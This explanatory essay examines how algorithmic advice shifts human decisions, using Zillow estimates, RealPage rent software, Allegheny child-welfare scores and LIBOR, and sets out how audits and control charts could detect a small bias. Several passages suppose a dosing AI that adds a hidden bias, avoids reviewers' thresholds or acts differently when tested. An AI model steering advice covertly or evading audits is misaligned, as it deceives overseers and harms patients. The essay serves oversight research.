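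Home valuations, rent recommendations and child-welfare risk scores allow this to different degrees. They come from specialised prediction programs rather than chatbots, and the records contain no evidence that any of these programs had an aim of its own.

### Home valuations that jumped when the algorithm changed

Zillow, an American property website, publishes automated value estimates, called Zestimates, for about 104 million homes. In March 2022 the company put their median error at 1.9 per cent for listed homes and 6.9 per cent for unlisted ones. A shift of 1 or 2 per cent in the estimate for an unlisted home would be well within the usual error.

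When Zillow updates its algorithm, its estimates for most homes change suddenly even though the homes have not. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used three updates from 2019. They saved the web pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks, so they knew which estimates people could have seen. They worked out how each update had revalued features such as floor area, and used only the changes in estimates that this revaluation predicted. The method assumes that buyers and sellers did not revalue the same features in the same way at the same time.

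Sellers asked for 0.733 per cent more when the estimate before listing was 1 per cent higher. The increase was 0.579 per cent for homes listed within about a month of an update, where the assumption is safest. Once a home was on the market, a 1 per cent higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081 per cent. For a $300,000 home, an extra $3,000 in the estimate would add about $2,200 to the asking price and, at a given asking price, about $240 to the sale price.

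The $240 leaves out anything the seller gains by asking for more, because it compares homes with the same asking price. It is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.005 to 0.157 per cent, based on 1,059 sales. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used algorithm updates and found a larger effect. In their data, an extra $10,000 in the visible estimate raised the expected sale price by about $1,500.

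Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019 and found that their sale prices also responded to random changes in the estimate. People relied on the estimate more when their private information made it harder to agree on a price. This fits the laboratory finding that anchors have more effect on people whose own judgement is vague.

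*Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* examines sellers whose homes Zillow had over- or undervalued. Sellers with inflated estimates set inflated asking prices, much as estate agents' valuations followed a list price. They later cut those prices by 2 per cent on average and waited three days longer for a sale, but still received more than sellers of similar homes with estimates that were too low. They were also more likely to take the home off the market. The comparison of sale prices excludes these withdrawn homes, so it may overstate how much a high estimate helps sellers.

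### Whether errors feed on themselves

Zillow's algorithm learns from asking prices and sale prices, which its own estimates have influenced. An error in an estimate could therefore affect those prices and re-enter the algorithm's data as if it were new evidence about the market.

Malik and Manzoor built a model in which this process gradually detaches prices from value. It starts with a company measuring its accuracy by comparing its estimates with later sale prices. Suppose a home is worth $300,000 but has an estimate of $330,000. If the buyer and seller ignore the estimate, the home sells for $300,000 and the measured error is $30,000. If the estimate raises the price halfway to $330,000, the home sells for $315,000 and the measured error halves to $15,000, even though the estimate is still $30,000 above the home's value.

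In the model, buyers and sellers see this apparent accuracy and rely on the estimates more, which makes the estimates look even more accurate. Eventually they rely on the estimates completely. Every estimate then matches its sale price, and neither has any connection with what buyers would have paid without the algorithm.

This outcome happens only if people trust the accuracy that the company reports and the company does not correct it. Malik and Manzoor say that the effects would be weaker, though still present, if buyers and sellers understood the feedback. The reliance they measured, about 15 per cent, is also far from complete. Their evidence for overconfidence is only suggestive. After an update in June 2021, Zillow's average error fell from 4.36 to 3.41 per cent, but its displayed range of likely values became wider, which would make sense if the earlier ranges had been too narrow.

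The measurement problem would affect a hospital too. Suppose the right dose is 100 units, the system suggests 110 and the doctor gives 104. An auditor who used the doctor's final dose as the benchmark would put the system's error at 6 units rather than 10.

Fu and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that errors in the estimates fade. They simulated 10,000 similar homes and changed the estimates by random amounts that averaged 20 per cent upwards. Prices jumped, then returned to normal within about 60 simulated weeks. Sellers, buyers and the algorithm each passed on only part of the error, so it shrank at every step. The algorithm also averaged prices across many homes, which reduced the effect of a mistake about any one of them.

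Fu and colleagues used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020 as a test with real data. Homes already on the market had fixed asking prices, so their sale prices showed how demand had changed in each neighbourhood. They removed the changes that features of the homes and areas could explain, then compared later listings in areas where demand had been surprisingly strong with those where it had been surprisingly weak. In July and August, asking prices were about 5 per cent higher in the strong areas. By September and October the gap was 2.7 per cent and no longer statistically significant, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a lasting gap of several per cent.

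In *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) object that the pandemic was a shock from outside the feedback loop, and that the simulation lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The second objection is only partly right, because nearly all the simulated errors were upward and they still faded.

In their model, a home always sells for the website's estimate or the owner's valuation, whichever is higher. An estimate that is too high therefore raises the price. If the estimate is too low, the home sells for its real value, and the difference is wrongly counted as a rise in the value of the location. Errors in both directions therefore push prices up. But this depends on a lasting shortage of homes for sale, and homes do not always sell at inflated estimates, since some sellers had to cut their prices or withdraw their homes.

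Malik and Manzoor disagree with the reassuring study less than it first appears. They also expect an error in one home's estimate to fade, and they predict no price bubbles, but they are concerned that reliance on the estimates grows over time. A simulation with fixed responses cannot be used to test that, and a few months of pandemic data are unlikely to show it.

Neither side tested the case that matters most for steering, in which the algorithm adds a new error in the same direction every time. Suppose half of the previous error carries over through sale prices, and the algorithm adds another 2 per cent with each new set of estimates. The total error grows from 2 per cent to 3, then 3.5, and levels off at 4, where it stays as long as the bias continues.

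### Gains from an imperfect estimate

*Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* concludes that Zillow's home-value estimates benefit both buyers and sellers on average, even though they influence prices, because they reduce uncertainty. Sellers who are surer of a home's value can hold out for a buyer who really wants it.

INFORMS, which published the study, reports in *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) that the Zestimate raised buyer surplus by an average of 5.94 per cent and seller profit by 4.36 per cent. Buyer surplus is the difference between what a home is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* gives slightly lower figures of 5.4 and 4.2 per cent. The researchers estimated these gains by fitting a market model to data on 4,027 properties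 in Pittsburgh. Poorer neighbourhoods gained more than rich ones, even though the Zestimate was less accurate there, because people there had been less certain of home values to begin with.

Many buyers and sellers gained even when the estimates were wrong. According to INFORMS, buyer surplus rose for 73 per cent of overvalued properties, but seller profit rose for only 44 per cent of undervalued ones.

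The model treats the estimate as an unbiased signal, so it cannot show what a consistent bias would do. But the result suggests one reason people might tolerate a biased adviser. If an unbiased system would raise a seller's profit by 4 per cent and bias cut that gain to 3 per cent, the seller would still earn more with the system than without it. The biased system would then look like a success when compared with having no system.

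### Rent recommendations that were hard to refuse

RealPage sells landlords software that recommends rents. By its own estimate, it has at least 80 per cent of the American market for such software. The US government and several states sued the company, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to help them align their rents. The amended complaint, included in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes in detail how people used the recommendations. The complaint presents one side's allegations, though it quotes internal documents and testimony.

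According to the complaint, a property manager received a recommended rent for each floor plan every morning and could accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different figure. Managers could approve many recommendations at once, but they had to refuse each one separately and give "specific business commentary". RealPage told them that this commentary had to name something the model could not take into account, such as building work nearby, and not just a preference for another price.

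A RealPage pricing adviser then read the explanation. If the adviser disagreed, or if the manager wanted to lower a rent that the program recommended raising, the dispute went to the manager's regional superior. A manager who thought a recommendation was 1 or 2 per cent too high would have had to decide whether the difference was worth an argument.

Landlords could also set the program to accept recommendations automatically. The default settings for this "auto-accept" function allowed changes of up to 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week. A $2,000 rent could therefore rise to $2,160 in a week without anyone approving the increase. With another setting, the program applied larger changes up to the limit, so a recommended rise of 5 per cent became 4 per cent under a 4 per cent limit.

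With auto-accept, the plausible range is in effect a setting. A recommendation within the limits becomes the rent, which corresponds to a weight of advice of 1. Because the limits apply to changes rather than to the rent itself, a series of permitted increases could add up to an increase that a manager would have questioned. The complaint alleges that RealPage trained its advisers to get clients to widen the limits over time. If a landlord did not want auto-accept at all, advisers were allegedly to suggest turning it on with limits of zero, so that later they would only have to argue for wider limits.

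RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1 per cent of it. Landlords across the country accepted between 40 and 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60 per cent of final prices were within 2.5 per cent of the recommendation, and more than 85 per cent were within 5 per cent. On a $2,000 rent, these margins are $20, $50 and $100. One RealPage employee said that the distance between the recommended and final prices is a better measure of influence than a count of acceptances, which also applies to studies of AI advice.

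But even a small distance does not prove influence. The programs used each landlord's own data as well as competitors' data, and a manager working alone might have chosen a similar rent. These figures include nothing like Zillow's updates, which changed the suggestion while the property stayed the same. ProPublica reports another of the prosecutors' examples, in which a landlord raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. Without a comparison with similar buildings that did not use it, this example cannot show how much rents would have risen anyway.

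The evidence of a commercial aim is much clearer. The Justice Department quotes RealPage describing its tool as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", even in a falling market. RealPage told one landlord that it could use competitors' data to identify when to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10. It also claimed that its software helped properties outperform their competitors by 2 to 7 per cent. If the allegations are right, RealPage pursued higher revenue through daily changes small enough to look like ordinary pricing.

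The landlords knew about this aim and shared it, unlike a doctor who is given inflated dose recommendations without knowing it. They had paid for a tool to raise revenue, so they had little reason to discount its advice. Tenants had the most reason to object, but they did not receive the recommendations. Some property managers might also have preferred lower rents that would fill empty flats sooner, and the need to justify rejecting a recommendation affected them most.

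In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws*, RealPage called claims against it "false and misleading" and argued that its software made for a healthier market.

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, subject to court approval. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when its software set rents, and would train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. WRE News' *RealPage Reaches Settlement with DOJ Over Rent Collusion Case* (2025) notes that the agreement included no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing.

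Several landlords, including Greystar, made their own agreements with the government. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports that Willow Bridge did too. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had made their claims moot.

Renters separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026.

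The $360 million does not measure how much the software raised rents, because a settlement can reflect the cost and risk of a trial as well as the strength of the evidence. The lawsuits also concerned coordination between competitors, so a vendor that nudged rents upwards using only public data might not have faced the same case.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The strongest field evidence that people can resist a wrong number comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. When the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the program labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

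For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong because database searches returned zeros for values that were not zero, such as parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and found that most were the same as, or very close to, the ones on the screen.

Staff took some account of the program. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they did not follow its errors closely. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. If they had relied on the score alone, the two rates would have been the same.

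Another comparison is between cases with roughly the same correct assessment but different displayed scores, much as Zillow's updates changed the estimate for an unchanged home. Among cases that should have been labelled mandatory, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

Staff seem to have been less successful at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake. They therefore resisted the mistaken labels to some extent, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Nobody knows how many of the wrongly labelled cases they would have investigated without the label. Below the highest group of scores, staff investigated overestimated cases about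 as often as correctly scored ones.

The staff had several advantages over a person who sees only a number. They had heard the caller's account, and they could look up the county's records directly, which still held the correct history when the program wrongly treated a family's history as empty. They had also learned to judge cases before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they could not separate the causes with their data. They also ask whether staff who joined after the program was introduced would have done as well.

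These results suggest that people shown a machine's number can still use their own judgement. The staff were making serious decisions at work, and they drew on other evidence even though a rule made some errors awkward to override. The online workers who saw altered COMPAS scores, by contrast, had only short descriptions of the defendants.

The protection may not extend to small numerical shifts. Hotline staff made a yes-or-no decision, and a family's real history could show that a low score was badly wrong. But a patient's chart may not show why 104 units is worse than 100. The main comparisons also combine errors of different sizes, so they do not show whether staff corrected scores that were off by only 1 point.

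De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of criminal sentences in Maryland that is closer to numerical advice. Human mistakes had made some recommended sentences too long or too short. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Hotline staff, by contrast, corrected high scores less than low ones. Which errors people resist may therefore depend on which mistake they fear more. For a hotline worker, missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit, so an adviser that erred towards investigation would meet less resistance.

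### Intent and small errors in field records

Zillow's updates and the fault in the county's system are useful to researchers because they changed the numbers for reasons unrelated to the particular case. For the same reason, researchers cannot learn from them how an adviser with an aim would behave. The evidence of RealPage's aim comes from its sales pitches, training material and employees, not from the rents. If an AI system had an aim that its developer did not know about, there might be no sales pitches or training material describing it.

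The records are also less informative about small errors than their precise figures make them seem. Fu and colleagues fitted a single rate to changes of every size in Zillow's estimates, so the response to very small changes could be much weaker than that rate. The curve fitted to the family doctors' risk estimates has the same limitation.

The hotline study is also limited because its benchmark was the score the same program would have given without the fault, so a bias in the program itself would not have counted as an error.

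## Whether audits and reviewers would find a small bias

Institutions often check numbers one case at a time. For example, a reviewer compares a dose with the patient's chart and queries it if it looks wrong. This catches large errors but is a poor way to find a small bias, because competent people already disagree by more than the size of the bias.

Suppose a dosing system is unbiased, and its suggestions differ from a reviewer's own figures with a standard deviation of 10 units. The reviewer queries any suggestion more than 20 units away. If the differences follow a bell curve, the reviewer queries 4.55 per cent of suggestions. If the system then adds 1 unit to every suggestion, the share rises to 4.66 per cent, or about one extra query in every 900 cases. A system that left out the extra unit whenever a suggestion was near the limit would cause no extra queries.

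Asking doctors is unlikely to reveal a small bias, since those in the sepsis experiment had a poor sense of how much the AI had influenced them. An auditor has a better chance of finding it by averaging many cases, because a consistent bias remains after random differences largely cancel out.

### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor subtracts a benchmark figure from each suggestion and averages the differences. The true average difference, δ, is the bias. The standard deviation of the individual differences, σ, combines the random errors of the system and the benchmark. If those errors are independent and have standard deviations of 6 and 8 units, σ is √(6² + 8²), or 10 units.

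An average of n differences has a standard error of σ/√n, which measures how much the average would vary from one audit to the next. At the usual 5 per cent level, the auditor reports a bias if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An unbiased system would fail this test by chance in 5 per cent of audits.

The auditor also wants a good chance of finding a bias that exists. This chance is the test's statistical power, and 80 per cent is a common target. On a bell curve, 80 per cent of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the middle, so the bias must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

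δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √n

Solving for n gives the number of cases:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)² ≈ 7.85 × (σ / δ)²

Halving the bias therefore quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. The table applies the formula, assuming that σ is 10 units and that doctors give the advice a weight of 0.4.

| Bias in the advice | Cases needed, auditing the advice | Cases needed, auditing final doses | Extra units given during the advice audit |
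|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units (0.2σ) | 196 | 1,230 | 157 |
| 1 unit (0.1σ) | 785 | 4,900 | 314 |
| 0.5 units (0.05σ) | 3,140 | 19,600 | 628 |

Auditing final doses takes more cases than auditing the AI's suggestions, because only 40 per cent of the bias reaches the final doses. If the final doses are as noisy as the suggestions, the auditor needs 1 / 0.4², or 6.25, times as many cases.

The last column shows that a smaller bias has an advantage for an adviser willing to wait. Halving the bias halves the extra drug in each dose but quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, so patients receive twice as much extra drug in total before the bias is found.

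Many institutions could collect this many cases. A doctor who used the system for 20 patients a day would see 785 cases in about eight weeks. The 10-unit bias in the earlier example, which no reviewer would have questioned in a single chart, would stand out after about ten patients. But an audit that is too small gives false reassurance. An audit of 196 cases would find a 1-unit bias only 29 per cent of the time, and a half-unit bias 11 per cent of the time.

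### When the calculation fails

The benchmark must be unbiased. If the benchmark doses average 1 unit too low, an unbiased system will seem to recommend doses 1 unit too high, and collecting more cases will make this wrong result more convincing. Doctors' final doses are a bad benchmark because the system has already influenced them.

The institution also has to keep every suggestion, including those that doctors overrode. If it stores only the final doses, the auditor has to do the more demanding calculation.

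A bias confined to a few cases is much harder to find. Suppose the system adds 5 units for one patient in twenty and nothing for the rest. The average bias is then a quarter of a unit, and an auditor would need about 12,600 cases to detect it. An auditor who knew which patients to look at would need only about 32 of them, roughly the number found in 640 cases.

Without that knowledge, the auditor could test many groups separately, but this would produce more false alarms. With twenty independent groups and no bias in any of them, at least one group would fail the test 64 per cent of the time. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would nearly double the number of cases needed in each group.

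### Building a benchmark

Independent experts can provide the benchmark by choosing doses for a random sample of patients without seeing the system's suggestions. The audit needs fewer estimates if one expert assesses each patient than if several do. With the errors assumed above, finding a 1-unit bias takes 785 patients with one estimate each. If four experts assessed every patient, the audit would need only about 410 patients but more than 1,600 estimates. Many experts should share the work so that no one person's habits become the benchmark.

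A second AI model could make the estimates more cheaply, but it might share the first system's bias. It would also have to make them without seeing the first system's number.

An auditor can also adapt the salary studies' method by running the same patient's file through the system twice, changing only which manufacturer supplies the drug. This removes differences between patients from the comparison. If repeated answers to the same file vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, about 16 pairs are enough to detect a 1-unit bias in favour of one manufacturer. Like those studies, the test would miss a bias that affected both versions equally.

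A system might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues found in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) that a human auditor working with an automated one identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. The automated auditor alone flagged only one. METR also has doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a further reason not to rely on such tests alone.

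### First estimates and withheld advice

If doctors record a dose before they see the suggestion, an auditor can calculate the weight of advice for every case. The system's influence is also easier to measure, because the change from first to final dose varies less than the doses themselves.

A hospital could test whether AI suggestions shift doses by hiding them for a random half of patients and comparing the final doses in the two halves. If doses vary between patients with a standard deviation of 30 units, detecting an average effect of 0.4 units would take about 88,000 patients in each half. If the hospital instead compares how far doctors moved from their first dose, and those changes have a standard deviation of 5 units, it would need about 2,450 in each half.

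Withholding advice in half the cases shows how much the system changes doses, but not whether the changes are mistakes. An unbiased system that corrected doctors' errors would also produce a difference between the two halves, so the hospital would still need a benchmark to tell a correction from a bias.

People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a system, which can distort this kind of trial. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. If a trial hides the advice in half of the cases, people get half the exposure they would in normal use, so they may adapt only half as much.

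Their formulas for yes-or-no decisions show how large the error can be. Suppose people who always receive advice eventually become 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and the advice is right 80 per cent of the time. A long trial that gave advice in a random half of cases would understate the benefit of the advice by 6 percentage points. If people instead learned to ignore the advice after seeing it make mistakes, the trial would overstate the benefit.

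The same reasoning suggests that a trial could underestimate numerical steering. If doctors gave the advice a weight of 0.3 at first and 0.5 after seeing it for every patient, a trial that showed it in half the cases might measure about 0.4. If the system's bias had also gradually shifted the doctors' own sense of the right dose, their doses would be too high even in the cases without advice, and comparing the two halves would miss that part of the effect.

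Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomises people rather than cases. Some people always receive advice, some never do, some start receiving it at staggered times, and some stop at staggered times. Comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it shows whether the advice has changed their unaided judgement. In dosing, this comparison could reveal a bias that doctors had absorbed.

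The design needs many participants. In simulations where people came to rely on the algorithm more, the design estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomising cases did, but only with at least 175 decision-makers when this adaptation was strong and about 3,700 when it was weak. Few hospitals could run a study of the larger size on their own.

### Watching for a bias over time

Factories use control charts to detect when a machine drifts, and a hospital could use them to monitor a dosing system. The simplest kind raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the expected one. This chart is almost useless for detecting a small bias, because it raises an alarm about once in 370 cases with no bias and about once in 353 with a bias of 0.1 standard deviations.

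A cumulative sum chart works much better because it adds up small differences. The hospital could take the amount by which each suggestion exceeds the benchmark, subtract half a unit, and add the result to a running total that never falls below zero. The total stays low if the system is unbiased, but climbs by about half a unit per case if it adds 1 unit each time. With a standard deviation of 10 units, a standard approximation shows that an alarm set at a total of about 390 units would give one false alarm per 10,000 cases on average, and would detect a 1-unit bias after about 600 cases.

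Comparing the system's suggestions with its own past average could reveal a change after a software update, but not a bias present from the first day. Some hospitals might use this method to save money.

### LIBOR, a bias within a range of honest answers

In one well-documented case, bankers shaded numbers for gain when reporting rates for the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a daily estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other. Some $300 trillion of financial contracts depended on it. Each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow. For the US dollar rate, the administrators dropped the four highest and four lowest of 16 submissions and averaged the rest.

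To help set LIBOR, a bank had to estimate what other banks would charge it for a loan, and several estimates could be reasonable. But the bank also held contracts whose payouts depended on LIBOR, so its traders had a reason to want a particular estimate.

The *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, reports that Barclays traders made at least 173 requests between January 2005 and May 2009 for dollar rate submissions that would suit their positions. One employee who submitted the rates moved them by one or two basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to comply, but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the resulting rates. Another believed market data could justify the bank's submissions even when the traders' requests might have influenced them.

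In March 2006, a trader asked for a low three-month LIBOR rate because the desk had contracts on about $80 billion that depended on it. The submitter told a colleague of that trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting," meaning 4.90 per cent instead of 4.91. If LIBOR itself had fallen by one basis point, the difference over three months would have been about $2 million. One bank's submission could move the average of eight by at most an eighth of a basis point, which would still have been worth up to $250,000.

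The routine check on submissions looked only for gross errors, so a shift of one basis point would easily have passed. Banks also did not have to submit records of their actual borrowing, which could have served as a benchmark. Dropping the extreme submissions did not prevent manipulation either. With submissions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, dropping the highest and lowest leaves an average of 3.5. If the bank that submitted 2 submits 6 instead, its number is still dropped, but the average rises to 4.5.

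The Financial Services Authority compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays submitted. About 70 per cent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 per cent were inconsistent, and the rest were unclear. Some submissions would have matched by chance, because rates also moved for ordinary reasons. The emails and instant messages were stronger evidence because they recorded both the request and the employee's agreement. In its own case, the American regulator described attempts to manipulate rates over four years, sometimes daily (CFTC, 2012).

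### How the manipulation came to light

In April and May 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some banks' submissions looked too low given the cost of insuring their debt against default. The banks seemed to be understating their borrowing costs to look healthier during the financial crisis. Investigations began in October 2008 and became public in March 2011, and Barclays settled in June 2012.

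Abrantes-Metz (2013), in *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens*, calls this a success for statistical screens, which search market data for suspicious patterns. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the screens triggered the investigations. Abrantes-Metz also helped develop one of the early screens and has an interest in their reputation. Abrantes-Metz accepts that screens can raise false alarms and miss real cheating, and argues that they should start an inquiry, much as a medical scan might lead to a biopsy.

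The newspaper's screen was also better suited to finding understatement during the crisis than to finding the small shifts that traders requested. Several banks were understating their rates, and the cost of insuring their debt provided an outside benchmark. The traders, however, wanted the rate higher on some days and lower on others.

An early academic screen had less success. In *LIBOR Manipulation?*, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues found that banks' submissions had been suspiciously similar until August 2007, but concluded that the evidence was "inconsistent with an effective manipulation of the level of the Libor". Barclays employees were accommodating traders' requests during part of the period studied. The conclusion could still be right about the published rate, because changes to one bank's submissions may have had little effect on it. But an auditor who relied on that conclusion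 could have missed the misconduct at Barclays.

The regulator, the Financial Services Authority, also had warnings that it failed to combine. It later reviewed its own records and concluded that, taken together, the information should have led it to consider the likelihood that banks were understating their rates. The clearest signs included two telephone calls from Barclays in March and April 2008.

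Researchers eventually found bias like the traders' by pooling far more data. In *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018) studied submissions from 2001 to 2012 in four currencies. They used each bank's share price to estimate whether it stood to gain from a higher or lower LIBOR, then tested whether its submissions over the next month were skewed in that direction.

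When a bank's exposure to LIBOR was one standard deviation higher, its average submission was about 0.07 basis points higher, or roughly 0.03 standard deviations. By the formula above, detecting an effect that small takes about 8,700 independent cases. The researchers had about 80,000 weekly submissions, which they averaged by month, but many of these came from the same banks and changed little over time.

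It was essential to know who stood to gain, because more than half of the estimated exposures changed direction within three months, and a bank's upward and downward shifts would have tended to cancel in a simple average. An auditor of an AI system faces the same problem if the system's aim calls for higher numbers in some cases and lower ones in others.

The exposure estimates were noisy, and for the five banks with suitable accounts they correlated only weakly with balance-sheet figures. Such noise is more likely to hide a link than to create one. The effect was strongest in the three-month dollar rate, where the most money was at stake, and among the banks that regulators later fined most heavily. It disappeared after 2010, when the investigations intensified.

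Gandhi and colleagues estimate that manipulation added about $33 billion to the panel banks' market value between 2001 and 2010. That total depends on the noisy exposure estimates, but it shows how much a fraction of a basis point could be worth when so many contracts used the rate. Their method could not establish whether a particular bank was manipulating its submissions at a particular time, and they thought it would be very hard to use while manipulation was under way.

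### What the Supreme Court decided

British prosecutors also brought criminal cases against individuals. Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, went to prison for conspiring to manipulate LIBOR, and his sentence after an appeal was 11 years. Carlo Palombo received a four-year sentence over EURIBOR, the euro equivalent. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025).

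Hayes admitted trying to get submitters to choose numbers that helped his trading, but said he wanted them to stay within the range of rates at which the bank could really borrow. The trial judge had told the jury that a submission could not be a genuine answer if anyone had considered the bank's commercial advantage. The UK Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. A bank could legitimately select a rate from within a range, and a submission was false only if it did not represent the submitter's actual opinion, which was for the jury to decide.

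The court said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and that a jury might treat the influence of trading interests as a sign that a rate was not genuine. It did not declare the practice honest. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) ruled out a retrial. An update that August added that the circumstances behind the successful appeals could also apply to five other past defendants.

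When a number is within a plausible range, proof of dishonesty may depend on what the adviser believed. The Barclays employee wrote that 91 was the right figure, but an AI system that suggested 110 units might leave no comparable record of a lower estimate. An institution could avoid part of this difficulty by prohibiting advisers from letting outside interests influence their numbers. The Financial Services Authority took this approach when it fined Barclays £59.5 million, partly for taking traders' positions into account at all.

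### What EU law requires

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator might struggle to use it against a system that added 1 unit to each dose, because the harm to any one patient could be slight or impossible to prove.

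The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many that grade students or assess borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as grading and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws.

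Being able to override a number helps only if the overseer has a reason to think it is wrong, and a small bias gives no such reason in a single case. The Act's requirement for automatic logs may be more useful. If the logs include every suggestion, an auditor can pool the suggestions, but will still need independent figures for the same cases to compare them with.
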